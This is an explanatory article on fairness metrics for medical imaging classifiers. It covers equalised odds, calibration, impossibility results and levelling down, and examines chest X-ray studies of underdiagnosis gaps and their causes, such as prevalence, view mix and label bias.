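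Comparing the mean gap with the difference in balanced accuracy helps show how two groups differ. The two values are equal if one group is worse on both sensitivity and FPR, but the difference in balanced accuracy is smaller if one group has higher values for both rates. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* proposes a comparison of this kind, but treats the second case as more unfair, because one group then gets more positive calls whether or not they are correct. That view makes sense when a positive call is a benefit, such as a loan. In diagnosis, lower accuracy seems the harder problem, since a new threshold can't repair it. Reporting each group's sensitivity and FPR would make the comparison unnecessary.

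### Perfect scores for useless classifiers

A program that calls every image negative satisfies equalised odds perfectly, because its sensitivity and FPR are both 0% in every group, but it detects no positive cases. Hardt and colleagues point out that any rule that ignores both the image and the group, such as a coin toss, also satisfies equalised odds.

Raising a real classifier's threshold can bring it close to this result. In the earlier example of two groups with shifted raw scores, the larger gap was 0.15 at a threshold of 1. Raising the threshold to 4 cuts that gap to 0.04, because sensitivity falls to 2% in one group and 7% in the other. The ratio score of Kurian and colleagues, however, rises from 0.29 to 0.76, because 2% is only about a third of 7%.

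A high threshold doesn't always narrow the gap, however. *FairREAD* tested four threshold rules on the same trained classifier:

| Threshold rule | Accuracy | Equalised-odds score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity closest to specificity in each group | 74% | 0.129 |
| Best geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity | 74% | 0.155 |
| Best sensitivity minus FPR | 74% | 0.176 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 87% | 0.377 |

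The threshold of 0.5 produced the best accuracy because most images don't show the finding and the classifier labelled almost all of them negative. It also produced the worst equalised-odds score, presumably because the classifier still detected a substantial share of cases in some groups and very few in others. The first three rules give almost identical accuracy, but their equalised-odds scores differ by up to 0.047, which is more than the 0.039 by which the full *FairREAD* method improved on ordinary training.

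### Closing a gap by harming the better-served group

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and an FPR of 10% in one group, and 80% and 20% in another. A hospital could achieve equalised odds by reversing, at random, one in eight of the classifier's calls for the first group. Sensitivity in that group would fall to 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80%, and the FPR would rise to 20%. Among 1,000 patients in that group, 100 of them ill, the classifier would miss 10 more cases and raise 90 more false alarms, with no benefit to anyone in the second group.

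*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) concludes that a trained classifier adjusted by the method Hardt and colleagues proposed performs no better than its weakest group, and often worse. Philosophers call this levelling down. Choosing thresholds and randomising some predictions lets each group reach any point on or below its ROC curve, down to the diagonal. Equalised odds requires a point that every group can reach, so the lowest curve limits performance for all groups.

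Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds partly by the incentives it creates. If a lender can't profit from being more accurate about one group, it has a reason to collect better data on the others. This argument is weaker in diagnosis, where patients in the better-served group bear much of the burden until the classifier improves.

Training methods can also narrow the gap between groups by lowering performance instead of raising it. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tested nine methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, mainly for the No finding label. Three of the methods add a training penalty that grows when scores for patients with the same label differ between groups. The researchers gradually increased the weight of this penalty and recorded the results for each race group.

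With a large enough penalty weight, all three methods achieved equalised odds. But any rise in a group's sensitivity came with a matching fall in its specificity, and AUROC fell sharply at those weights. Calibration also worsened, as expected, because calibration and equalised odds conflict. When the researchers chose the weight that gave the best AUROC for the worst-off group, the penalty was small and the gaps between groups remained. None of the three methods did better for the worst-off group than training the classifier on equal numbers of images from each group.

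Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a classifier by how well it performs for its worst-off group. They note that a developer can always equalise the error rates of a classifier that does well by this measure by making it worse for everyone else, whereas the reverse is much harder. Their experiments tested changes to training but not adjustments to a finished classifier, so they don't show that narrowing a gap always harms someone.

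*MEDFAIR* compared 11 training methods on MIMIC-CXR, using AUROC instead of equalised odds. Sharpness-aware minimisation had the smallest gap between White and non-White patients, at 0.1 points compared with 0.9 under ordinary training. A developer who selected by the gap alone would have chosen this method, even though it had the lowest AUROC for both groups. For the worse-off group, its AUROC was 82.5, compared with 85.5 under ordinary training. The method with the highest AUROC for that group, at 86.4, had one of the two widest gaps.

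### A penalty aimed at the worst-off groups

In May 2026, Kurian and colleagues published a training method that targets equalised odds directly. They argue that a classifier can overdiagnose one group, with high sensitivity and a high FPR, and underdiagnose another, with both rates low, and that these opposite errors cancel in AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the errors don't strictly cancel. *FairREAD* shows that AUROC gaps and equalised-odds scores can also move in opposite directions during training. For fractures, one earlier method narrowed the AUROC gap from 0.164 to 0.129 while the equalised-odds score rose from 0.220 to 0.252, although results varied between runs by about as much as that rise.

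The new method works on each small batch of training images. Among images with the finding, it identifies the age, race or sex group with the lowest average score, which is the one most at risk of underdiagnosis. It then adds a penalty if that group's lowest-scoring images don't rank above the images without the finding:

penalty = max(0, log Σ exp(ℓ) + log Σ exp(−ℓ))

Here ℓ is an image's raw score. The first sum covers all images without the finding in the batch, and the second covers the chosen group's images with it. The sums act as smooth versions of the highest and lowest scores, so training doesn't depend on one extreme image. A second penalty, with the roles reversed, covers overdiagnosis in the group whose images without the finding score highest. Neither penalty measures the gap between groups, so making the classifier worse for better-served patients would generally not reduce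 either penalty.

The researchers compared the method with ordinary training and five existing methods, repeating each experiment with six random seeds. Their ratio score, averaged over age, race and sex, changed as follows:

| | Ordinary training | New method | Best existing method | Change in AUROC with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, 3,300 eye scans | 0.354 | 0.226 | 0.252 | −0.006 |
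| Three chest findings, 82,282 X-rays | 0.254 | 0.127 | 0.154 | −0.007 |

The improvement over ordinary training is large, and the small fall in AUROC makes severe levelling down unlikely. The lead over the best existing method is smaller than the reported standard errors, though that method lowered AUROC by 0.061 on the eye scans. The paper gives ratios, not each group's rates, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better results in the worst-off groups and how much from a changed operating point in the others. The X-ray set includes only patients with at least one of the three findings, so a false positive there is a patient who has one of the other two. The FPR gap could be different among healthy people.

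### A narrower FPR gap and a wider sensitivity gap

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a pneumonia study whose classifier raised more false alarms in women than in men, reports each group's rates. The researchers retrained the classifier with equal numbers of images from each sex, with and without pneumonia, and added a second network that penalised the classifier for learning features that reveal a patient's sex. They then chose a new shared threshold by the same rule as before and tested both versions on the same 1,000 images.

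| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, women (of 250) | 73 | 69 |
| False positives, men (of 250) | 55 | 63 |
| Pneumonia detected, women (of 250) | 200 | 201 |
| Pneumonia detected, men (of 250) | 205 | 215 |
| FPR gap | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Sensitivity gap | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| AUROC, women | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| AUROC, men | 0.882 | 0.878 |

The difference in false positives between women and men shrank from 18 to 6. Women had 4 fewer false positives and men had 8 more, so two-thirds of the narrowing came from worse results for men. The classifier also detected 10 more cases of pneumonia in men, but only 1 more in women.

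The larger of the two gaps fell from 0.073 to 0.056, and their mean fell from about 0.05 to 0.04. The retrained classifier is therefore fairer by either score but less fair by equal opportunity, because the sensitivity gap nearly tripled. That increase may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the later gap (−0.006 to 0.122) includes the earlier value.

The men's results look mostly like a move along their ROC curve, since their sensitivity and FPR both rose while their AUROC barely changed. The threshold also fell, from 0.462 to 0.425. The women's AUROC rose a little, so retraining may have produced a small real improvement for them. The researchers suggest that the new classifier is better suited to settings where false alarms lead to needless scans, antibiotics and admissions than to triage or screening, where a missed pneumonia may do more harm. They don't describe it as fairer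 overall.

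## Why calibrated scores and equal error rates conflict

When Zhang and colleagues moved chest X-ray classifiers closer to equalised odds, calibration got worse. Much of this conflict is mathematical. If a finding is more common in one group than in another, scores that correspond to the same probability of the finding in both groups will usually produce different error rates.

### Two calibrated groups

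In this invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 images each, and the classifier gives every image a score of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so 20% of the images scored 0.2 have the finding, as do 50% of those scored 0.5 and 80% of those scored 0.8.

| Score | Images in A | With the finding | Images in B | With the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 500 | 100 |
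| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 590 | 1,000 | 410 |

At a threshold of 0.6, only the images scored 0.8 count as positive. The last column of the next table shows the effect of giving B its own, lower threshold.

| | A, threshold 0.6 | B, threshold 0.6 | B, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
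| Sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

At the shared threshold, an auditor who checks calibration, AUROC or PPV finds no gap, but one who checks equalised odds finds a sensitivity gap of 0.29 and an FPR gap of 0.18. The classifier misses 61% of the cases in B and 32% of those in A because a much larger share of B's cases have low or middling scores.

Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 shrinks both gaps to 0.08, with B now having the higher rates. The classifier finds 150 more cases in B but raises 150 more false alarms, so B's PPV falls to 0.62. It also labels images with the same risk differently. Each group has 300 images with a score of 0.5 and a true risk of 50%, and the classifier now labels B's positive and A's negative.

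The PPVs at 0.6 are equal only because the example has a single score above that threshold. With a shared threshold of 0.4, PPV would be 0.69 in A and 0.62 in B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that scores can be well calibrated and still give unequal PPVs at a particular threshold.

### The identity behind the table

As with the false discovery rates earlier, the ratio of wrong to correct positive calls in a group is (FPR ÷ sensitivity) × (1 − p)/p, where p is the prevalence. The same ratio is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two equal and solving for FPR gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

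FPR = sensitivity × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The table satisfies it in all three columns:

- A at 0.6: 0.68 × 1.44 × 0.25 = 0.24
- B at 0.6: 0.39 × 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.07
- B at 0.4: 0.76 × 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.32

If PPV is the same in both groups, the last factor is the same too. The middle factor is about twice as large in A, so the ratio of FPR to sensitivity must also be about twice as large in A. The groups can then match on sensitivity or on FPR, but not both, unless the classifier produces no false positives in either group.

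Chouldechova was explaining a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not. The tool's developer answered that a high-risk rating was correct equally often in both groups. Both claims were accurate. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal PPVs the ratio of FPR to sensitivity had to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

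The same arithmetic applies to chest X-rays. Glocker and colleagues' Boston results for pleural effusion imply PPVs of about 59% for White patients and 52% for Black patients. The two groups had similar ROC curves, so a hospital could roughly match the error rates by lowering the threshold for Black patients, but their PPV would then fall to about 44%, widening the gap from 7 points to 15.

### The impossibility results for scores

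The identity concerns yes-or-no calls. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Among people without the finding, the average score is the same in both groups.
- Among people with the finding, the average score is the same in both groups.

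All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal. The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people with the finding. In group A, for instance, 200 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.8 = 590. If x is the average score of people without the finding and y the average score of people with it, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

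For each group, this equation gives a straight line whose slope depends on prevalence. If x and y are the same in both groups, the point (x, y) must lie on both lines. Lines for two different prevalences meet only at x = 0 and y = 1, where everyone with the finding scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. In the example, y is 0.68 in A and 0.54 in B, and x is 0.46 in A and 0.32 in B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal across groups. Neither result depends on how the scores are produced, so both would also apply to a radiologist's probability estimates.

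Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied a weaker requirement in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They kept calibration but required the groups to match on only one quantity, which could be x, 1 − y, or a weighted sum of the two. This is sometimes possible, but matching on two different weightings again requires a perfect classifier whenever prevalence differs between the groups.

Pleiss and colleagues' method takes the group with the lower error and replaces a random share of its scores with the group's prevalence. The scores stay calibrated because the people chosen at random have the finding at the same rate as their group. But the method makes the classifier worse for one group and better for no one, and it chooses at random who loses out. Pleiss and colleagues find this troubling, especially because they prove that no other method has lower error if the original classifiers can't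 be improved.

Some classifiers, including the one in the example, cannot achieve even this. Images with the finding score 0.68 on average in A and 0.54 in B. To match them, A's average would have to fall to 0.54, but giving every image in A the group's prevalence as its score would lower it only to 0.59. The average scores of images without the finding cannot be matched either, for the same reason. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with COMPAS, whose scores were not accurate enough for the adjustment to work. In a small dataset on heart conditions, however, they weighted missed cases three times as heavily as false alarms and found that the combined error was already almost equal for middle-aged and older adults.

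### How calibrated scores can give equal error rates

According to Petersen and colleagues, a calibrated classifier can have equal sensitivity and FPR across groups (equalised odds), although people often take these theorems to mean it can't. When prevalence differs, calibration rules out separation, the condition that images with the same true label have the same distribution of scores in every group. Equalised odds is a weaker condition because it depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls.

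Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when calibrated scores and a shared threshold t can produce a given set of positive and negative calls. In every group, the share of images with the finding must be at least t among positive calls and below t among negative calls. If so, each image's new score can be the observed frequency of the finding among images in its group that got the same call.

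This works for groups A and B at a threshold of 0.6. Images that scored 0.8 stay positive, those that scored 0.2 stay negative, and a lottery decides the rest:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Images scored 0.5 that become positive | 38 of 300 | 262 of 300 |
| Sensitivity | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| FPR | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| New score of positive images (also the PPV) | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| New score of negative images | 0.37 | 0.22 |

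The new scores are calibrated within each group. Every image classified as positive scores above 0.6, every image classified as negative scores below it, and the error rates are equal between the groups. PPV now differs between the groups, as the identity requires. The average scores of images with the finding also differ, so the result doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

Hospitals are unlikely to use this. A patient whose image shows a 50% risk has a 13% chance of a positive call in group A and 87% in group B. The new scores are also less informative, with AUROC falling from 0.754 to 0.71 in both groups. Reich and Vijaykumar add a step that keeps the new scores as accurate as the constraints allow, but their method still needs some randomisation.

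Whether a workable solution exists also depends on the threshold. At 0.7 the original scores would give the same calls as at 0.6, but B's PPV would have to reach 0.70 after the adjustment. No rule that matches the error rates raises B's PPV above 0.66, so the only solution is to call nobody positive. A more accurate classifier would widen the range of workable thresholds.

For COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, Reich and Vijaykumar used a threshold of 0.54 and removed the racial gaps in both error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found calibration incompatible with equal false positive rates for the same tool, but they measured the false positive rate as the average score of people who did not reoffend, rather than the share of them above a threshold. In a second test, on data about paying household bills, Reich and Vijaykumar equalised only sensitivity.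 This raised a simulated lender's losses slightly, from 0.517 to 0.532, and requiring calibration as well did not raise them further.

### Shifted scores or different risks?

Group B's missed cases don't come from a fault in its scores, but faulty scores can also cause missed cases. Suppose a group C has the same patients as A, but the classifier understates their odds of having the finding by a factor of four. Images that should score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 now score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.06. At a threshold of 0.6, none counts as positive, so C's sensitivity is 0.

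B and C differ in calibration, with an ECE of 0 for B and 0.27 for C. Multiplying C's odds by four gives it the same scores and error rates as A, which removes the gap. B is already calibrated, so recalibrating it leaves its gap unchanged. An auditor can therefore recalibrate each group on separate images, reapply the shared threshold and measure the remaining gap. If prevalence were equal, the earlier pair of groups with shifted raw scores would behave like A and C, because the same score corresponded to odds of disease 2.7 times as high in one group as in the other.

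COMPAS scores show this kind of shift between women and men. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A shared threshold therefore holds women to a stricter standard than men.

When scores are calibrated within each group, error rates still differ whenever the groups' risks are spread differently, because error rates count everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. Better data would not necessarily close the gap. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor, with unlimited representative data and knowledge of each person's group, generally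 performs unequally across groups.

They also propose a test for this. The auditor weights the whole population so that its score distribution matches one group's, then compares the weighted error rates with that group's own. If scores mean the same thing in every group, the two sets of rates should match. In the example, weighting all 2,000 images to match B's score distribution gives a sensitivity of 0.39 and an FPR of 0.07, exactly B's values, so the difference in score distributions explains the whole gap.

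Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that it is often better to treat people with the same risk alike than to equalise error rates. They assume that the labels are accurate and that a given kind of mistake does the same harm to everyone. An auditor still has reason to worry about the gap, because patients in B who have the finding are nearly twice as likely as those in A to be missed, which is the harm that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to in triage.

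Calibration also does not prove that a classifier predicts as accurately as it could for a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that rates minority applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated even though it turns away creditworthy people in poorer areas. Likewise, a classifier that gave every image in B the group's prevalence as its score would be calibrated but miss every case at a threshold of 0.6. Comparing AUROC as well would reveal this problem. Pfohl and colleagues similarly warn that a badly fitted model can pass their own test.

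### Equal error rates with miscalibrated scores

Two groups can also have equal error rates when the same score corresponds to different risks in each group. Suppose a visible sign appears in 60% of images with a disease and 10% of images without it, in both groups. Each group has 1,000 images, but the disease is four times as common in group D as in group E. The classifier detects only whether the sign is present, so it scores all images with the sign 0.67, their average risk across both groups. It scores all other images 0.13. The threshold is 0.5.

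| | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 40% | 10% |
| Images with the sign | 300 | 150 |
| Of these, with the disease | 240 | 60 |
| True risk at a score of 0.67 | 80% | 40% |
| Sensitivity / FPR | 60% / 10% | 60% / 10% |
| Sensitivity / FPR after recalibrating each group | 60% / 10% | 0% / 0% |

The score understates the risk in D and overstates it in E, but an audit of error rates would not detect this. Calibrating the scores within each group lowers the score for patients with the sign in E to 40%, which is below the threshold. The gap in sensitivity between the groups then grows from zero to 60 percentage points.

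Pfohl and colleagues call this situation label shift, meaning that the disease looks the same in every group and only its prevalence differs. A model with no information about group membership will then have equal error rates across groups at every threshold, whether or not it is accurate. In their simulations, adding each person's group as an input restored calibration and improved net benefit, which weighs cases found against false alarms, but sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions.

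A model can also infer group membership without being given it. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the input reveals who belongs to which group, the best-fitting model makes the same predictions as one given the group directly, so it is calibrated within groups and its error rates can diverge. In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues found that the features disease classifiers had learned from medical images held substantial information about patients' age, race and sex. They froze those features and trained a simple model to predict each attribute from them.

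### 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels (no finding, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and enlarged heart) and four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race). For each combination of label and attribute, they used six training methods, with 12 settings per method and three random seeds per setting. One method was ordinary training, two gave more weight to some groups, two penalised the network for learning features that reveal the group, and one averaged the network's weights over the course of training.

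Several of these methods narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUROC. With ordinary training, for example, the false negative rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between the youngest adults and the over-80s, while other methods closed that gap with a similar AUROC.

The cost showed up in calibration. For the No finding label, the researchers compared each classifier's FPR gap with its ECE gap and found that when one was small, the other tended to be large:

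| Groups compared | Correlation between FPR gap and ECE gap (R) |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–40 and 80–100 | −0.85 |
| Women and men | −0.73 |
| White and Black patients | −0.64 |
| White men and Black women | −0.45 |

An R of −1 would mean the points lie exactly on a falling line. For age, R² suggests that one gap accounts for 72% of the variation in the other, compared with only 20% for sex combined with race. Small samples are unlikely to explain the pattern, because even the smallest of these groups had about 5,000 images. Classifiers with narrower FPR gaps also had lower F1 scores and average precision, a measure much like AUPRC.

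Reich and Vijaykumar's result means that equal error rates at one threshold don't make such a trade-off inevitable. The training methods may have caused it, because hiding the group from the network pushes the groups' whole score distributions together, and calibration rules out that kind of match.

Classifiers whose features revealed more about a patient's group had wider error-rate gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and "No finding" and 0.71 for race and effusion. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shortcuts, where a classifier uses a patient's apparent age or race instead of signs of disease. Label shift could also explain the correlation. A classifier that can detect a patient's group can adjust its scores to the group's prevalence, which improves calibration and widens the error-rate gap. Both explanations can be true, since a link between race and disease can be accurate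 for one hospital's patients but unreliable at another.

Differences in prevalence don't fully explain the gaps. When the researchers rebalanced the test images so that each combination of age and race had the same prevalence, some gaps shrank, including the race gap for "No finding", but others remained significant.

### Small gaps that don't carry over to other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston classifiers on images from five other collections. Classifiers with a high AUROC in Boston tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but their error-rate gaps were much less predictable. For effusion, the gap between age groups in Boston strongly predicted the gap elsewhere (R = 0.98). For pneumothorax, classifiers with smaller gaps between groups defined by both sex and race in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere (R = −0.50). Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute,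 five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5.

One classifier trained at Stanford to recognise "No finding" had almost the same underdiagnosis rate (its FPR) for women and men on Stanford images, with a difference of −0.1 points. On the Boston images, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women than for men. It had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

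Some of this may come from the threshold, because the researchers chose the one with the best F1 score separately for each dataset, and the "No finding" label is four times as common in the Boston images as in the Stanford images. The change could also come from differences between the hospitals' patients. Even a classifier that was perfectly calibrated at both hospitals would have different error-rate gaps if the groups' risks were spread differently at each.

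Yang and colleagues compared two ways to choose a classifier using images from only one hospital, over 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute. Choosing the one whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller error-rate gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. But a classifier that lacks information about the group can't adjust to the group's prevalence, so a hospital that adopts one should check whether its scores are calibrated for each group of its own patients.

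## Patient mix and biased labels as causes of a measured gap

A classifier can show different gaps at two hospitals because their patients differ. Within one hospital, one group may also be younger than another, have different diseases or get more of its X-rays at the bedside. Doctors may miss more of its illnesses, which makes its labels less accurate. Each of these can produce a gap in an audit, but they call for different remedies. Much of the argument about how to tell these causes apart concerns the 2021 underdiagnosis study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues.

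### The 2022 critiques

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, list three ways in which patient groups in the chest X-ray collections may differ:

- Population shift: the groups differ in size and in characteristics such as age.
- Prevalence shift: some diseases are more common in one group than in another.
- Annotation shift: similar images get different labels in different groups, for example because doctors overlook illness more often in one of them.

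Under population and prevalence shift, a given appearance still means the same disease in every group. Sensitivity and FPR then tend to rise or fall together, as they did in the 2021 study, and developers can correct for the shift by resampling, reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds. Under annotation shift, the same appearance is labelled differently in different groups. Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the images is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

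As an example of the first two shifts, they give the share of women in CheXpert with a No finding label:

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Women under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

The label is three times as common among younger Black women as among older White women. A classifier that can infer age from the image will tend to classify young patients as healthy, so a shared threshold will give them a higher underdiagnosis rate. Most of the highest rates in the 2021 study were among young patients.

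Bernhardt and colleagues also object to the test labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so any bias in the training labels is also in the test labels. The predictions of a classifier that has learned to miss illness in one group would match the biased test labels and might show no gap, while those of a fair classifier would differ from the labels wherever doctors had missed an illness, and so would show one. An auditor who interprets a gap as underdiagnosis by the classifier has to assume that the test labels are mostly correct in every group. But then the training labels would be mostly correct too, and the classifier could not have learned its bias from them.

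The labels are also noisy. The program that labelled CheXpert had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "No finding" when researchers checked it against radiologists, and such errors matter most in small intersectional groups. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that the study could not separate bias in the classifiers from bias in the data, not that the classifiers were fair.

A second critique is *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022). According to Lotfinia and colleagues' summary, auditors must account for these factors before they attribute a difference to a group. Age, for example, is a confounding factor if it differs between race groups and also affects the classifier's error rate.

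### The original researchers' reply

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied in the same journal. According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, they agreed with several of the points, including those about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of a language-processing program to assign the "No finding" label. They maintained that the datasets are biased and that developers must address this before anyone uses the classifiers in a clinic.

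Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already conceded some of this in their 2021 paper. They warned that labels from clinical records are not an unbiased ground truth, and that nobody had checked how accurate the labelling programs were for different groups. They expected any algorithm to show similar gaps, because the gaps probably originated in the data.

The two sides therefore disagree less about what causes the gaps than about what conclusions to draw from them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues do not think a cause in the data excuses the result, and they want equal underdiagnosis rates even where prevalence differs.

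They also argued that the classifiers amplify doctors' mistakes. The underdiagnosis rate counts only patients whose records show a disease, so the patients it counts as missed are people whose illness doctors had found. These errors add to any that doctors had already made by missing a disease.

If doctors missed illness in one group, a perfect classifier would call some patients labeled "No finding" ill, so it would seem to overdiagnose that group. The 2021 study mostly found more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis in under-served groups, so missed illnesses in the test labels can't explain its main result by themselves. But differences in age or disease could explain it, and so could missed illnesses in the training labels, if the classifier learned from them. Critics are right that the study can't show which of these was the cause.

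### Matching patients on age and disease

Glocker and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the first critique, tested how much of the race gap comes from patient mix. They kept the classifier unchanged and resampled the test images so that the race groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence.

| Black / White patients | Original test set | Resampled test set |
|---|---|---|
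| No finding, FPR, Boston | 25% / 19% | 21% / 20% |
| No finding, FPR, Stanford | 23% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Pleural effusion, FPR, Boston | 15% / 22% | 16% / 22% |
| Pleural effusion, FPR, Stanford | 16% / 21% | 18% / 21% |
| Pleural effusion, sensitivity, Boston | 79% / 84% | 80% / 85% |
| Pleural effusion, sensitivity, Stanford | 71% / 77% | 72% / 78% |

In Boston, the AUROC for No finding was 0.85 for both groups in the original test set. Resampling cut the underdiagnosis gap there from 6 points to 1 and removed it at Stanford. The effusion gaps hardly changed, except for the FPR gap at Stanford, which narrowed from 5 points to 3.

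Matching on prevalence can change the underdiagnosis rate because that rate depends on which illnesses patients have. In the original Boston test set, 38% of the images of ill White patients showed an effusion, compared with 26% for ill Black patients. Suppose, hypothetically, that the classifier wrongly labels as healthy 5% of patients with an effusion and 30% of patients with other diseases, whatever their race. The underdiagnosis rate would then be about 21% for White patients and 23% for Black patients, so the mix of diseases could account for a good part of a 6-point gap.

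Glocker and colleagues also tested each hospital's classifier on the other hospital's images. On the Boston images, the Stanford classifier had the same FPRs for No finding as the Boston one, 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients. They take this to suggest that the gap comes from the makeup of the test set rather than from bias in the model. The matching rates are weaker evidence against biased labels, because the same kind of program labelled both collections and doctors at both hospitals may overlook illness in the same groups. The researchers also point out that resampling can't correct wrong labels.

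For pleural effusion, they conclude that the models are worse at detecting the disease in Black patients. The Stanford results give this some support, with an AUROC after resampling of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. In Boston the AUROC was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients, so the measured gap there looks more like a shifted operating point than worse detection.

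Gaps in disease labels also persisted when Lotfinia and colleagues compared race groups within the same hospital, age band and type of X-ray view. The race gap in FPR was significant in 88 of their 117 chest classifiers, compared with 114 when they matched on hospital alone. Some of that drop may only reflect the smaller number of patients in each comparison. They did not match patients on their other diseases, so differences in those diseases could still contribute to the gap.

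### Radiograph views

Anteroposterior X-rays are often taken at the bedside, so they tend to show sicker patients than posteroanterior X-rays, for which patients usually stand. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* compared the two views in 112,104 NIH images. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a recorded consolidation were 3.3 times as high in anteroposterior images, and the odds of a recorded effusion were 1.7 times as high. A classifier can therefore use the view to help predict disease without detecting any sign of it.

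The mix of X-ray views can differ between racial groups. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that the share of X-rays that were anteroposterior ranged from 66% to 76% across four race and ethnicity groups.

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, used two popular chest X-ray datasets to show that how hospitals take and process images influences models trained to predict a patient's race. He then set a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which reduced the underdiagnosis gap between race groups.

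This approach avoids several drawbacks of separate thresholds for each race. The hospital doesn't need to know the patient's race, it usually has the view on record, and it can set each threshold using many images from all groups.

View mix alone can explain only a limited gap, however. If a classifier's error rate depends on the view but not on race, then

gap between groups = difference in share of anteroposterior images × difference in error rate between views

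If one view makes up 76% of one racial group's images and 66% of the other's, and the error rate is 30% in one view and 10% in the other, the groups' overall error rates would differ by only 2 percentage points. A much larger race gap would need either a bigger difference in error rates between the views or another cause.

### Patients whose history already suggests the disease

AUROC can also depend on patient mix, even though it does not depend on prevalence. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, studied this with MIMIC-CXR patients who had earlier hospital admissions. For each of 13 findings, they trained a text classifier to predict the X-ray label from the discharge summaries of those admissions. Its output is a pre-test probability, an estimate of how likely the finding was before the X-ray.

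The researchers then tested an image classifier on patients with low, medium and high pre-test probabilities. AUROC tended to be lower among the high-probability patients, whose doctors already had the most reason to suspect the disease.

They also tested how well the classifier did when a patient's history gave no clue to the answer. In one test, they paired each image that showed a finding with one that didn't, from a patient with almost the same pre-test probability. In another, they kept all the images but weighted each one by

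overall share of images with that label ÷ probability of that label given the patient's history

For a finding with a prevalence of 10%, a patient with a pre-test probability of 40% gets a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 if the finding is present and 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 if it is absent. This gives more weight to cases where the outcome differs from what the patient's history would suggest. Performance fell in both tests, with the larger drop in the matched pairs.

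One explanation is that the classifier partly infers a patient's history from the image. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier appeared to detect collapsed lungs well partly because some patients already had a chest drain, which is the treatment. Another explanation is that high-risk patients with and without a finding look more alike. Their analysis can't rule out either explanation.

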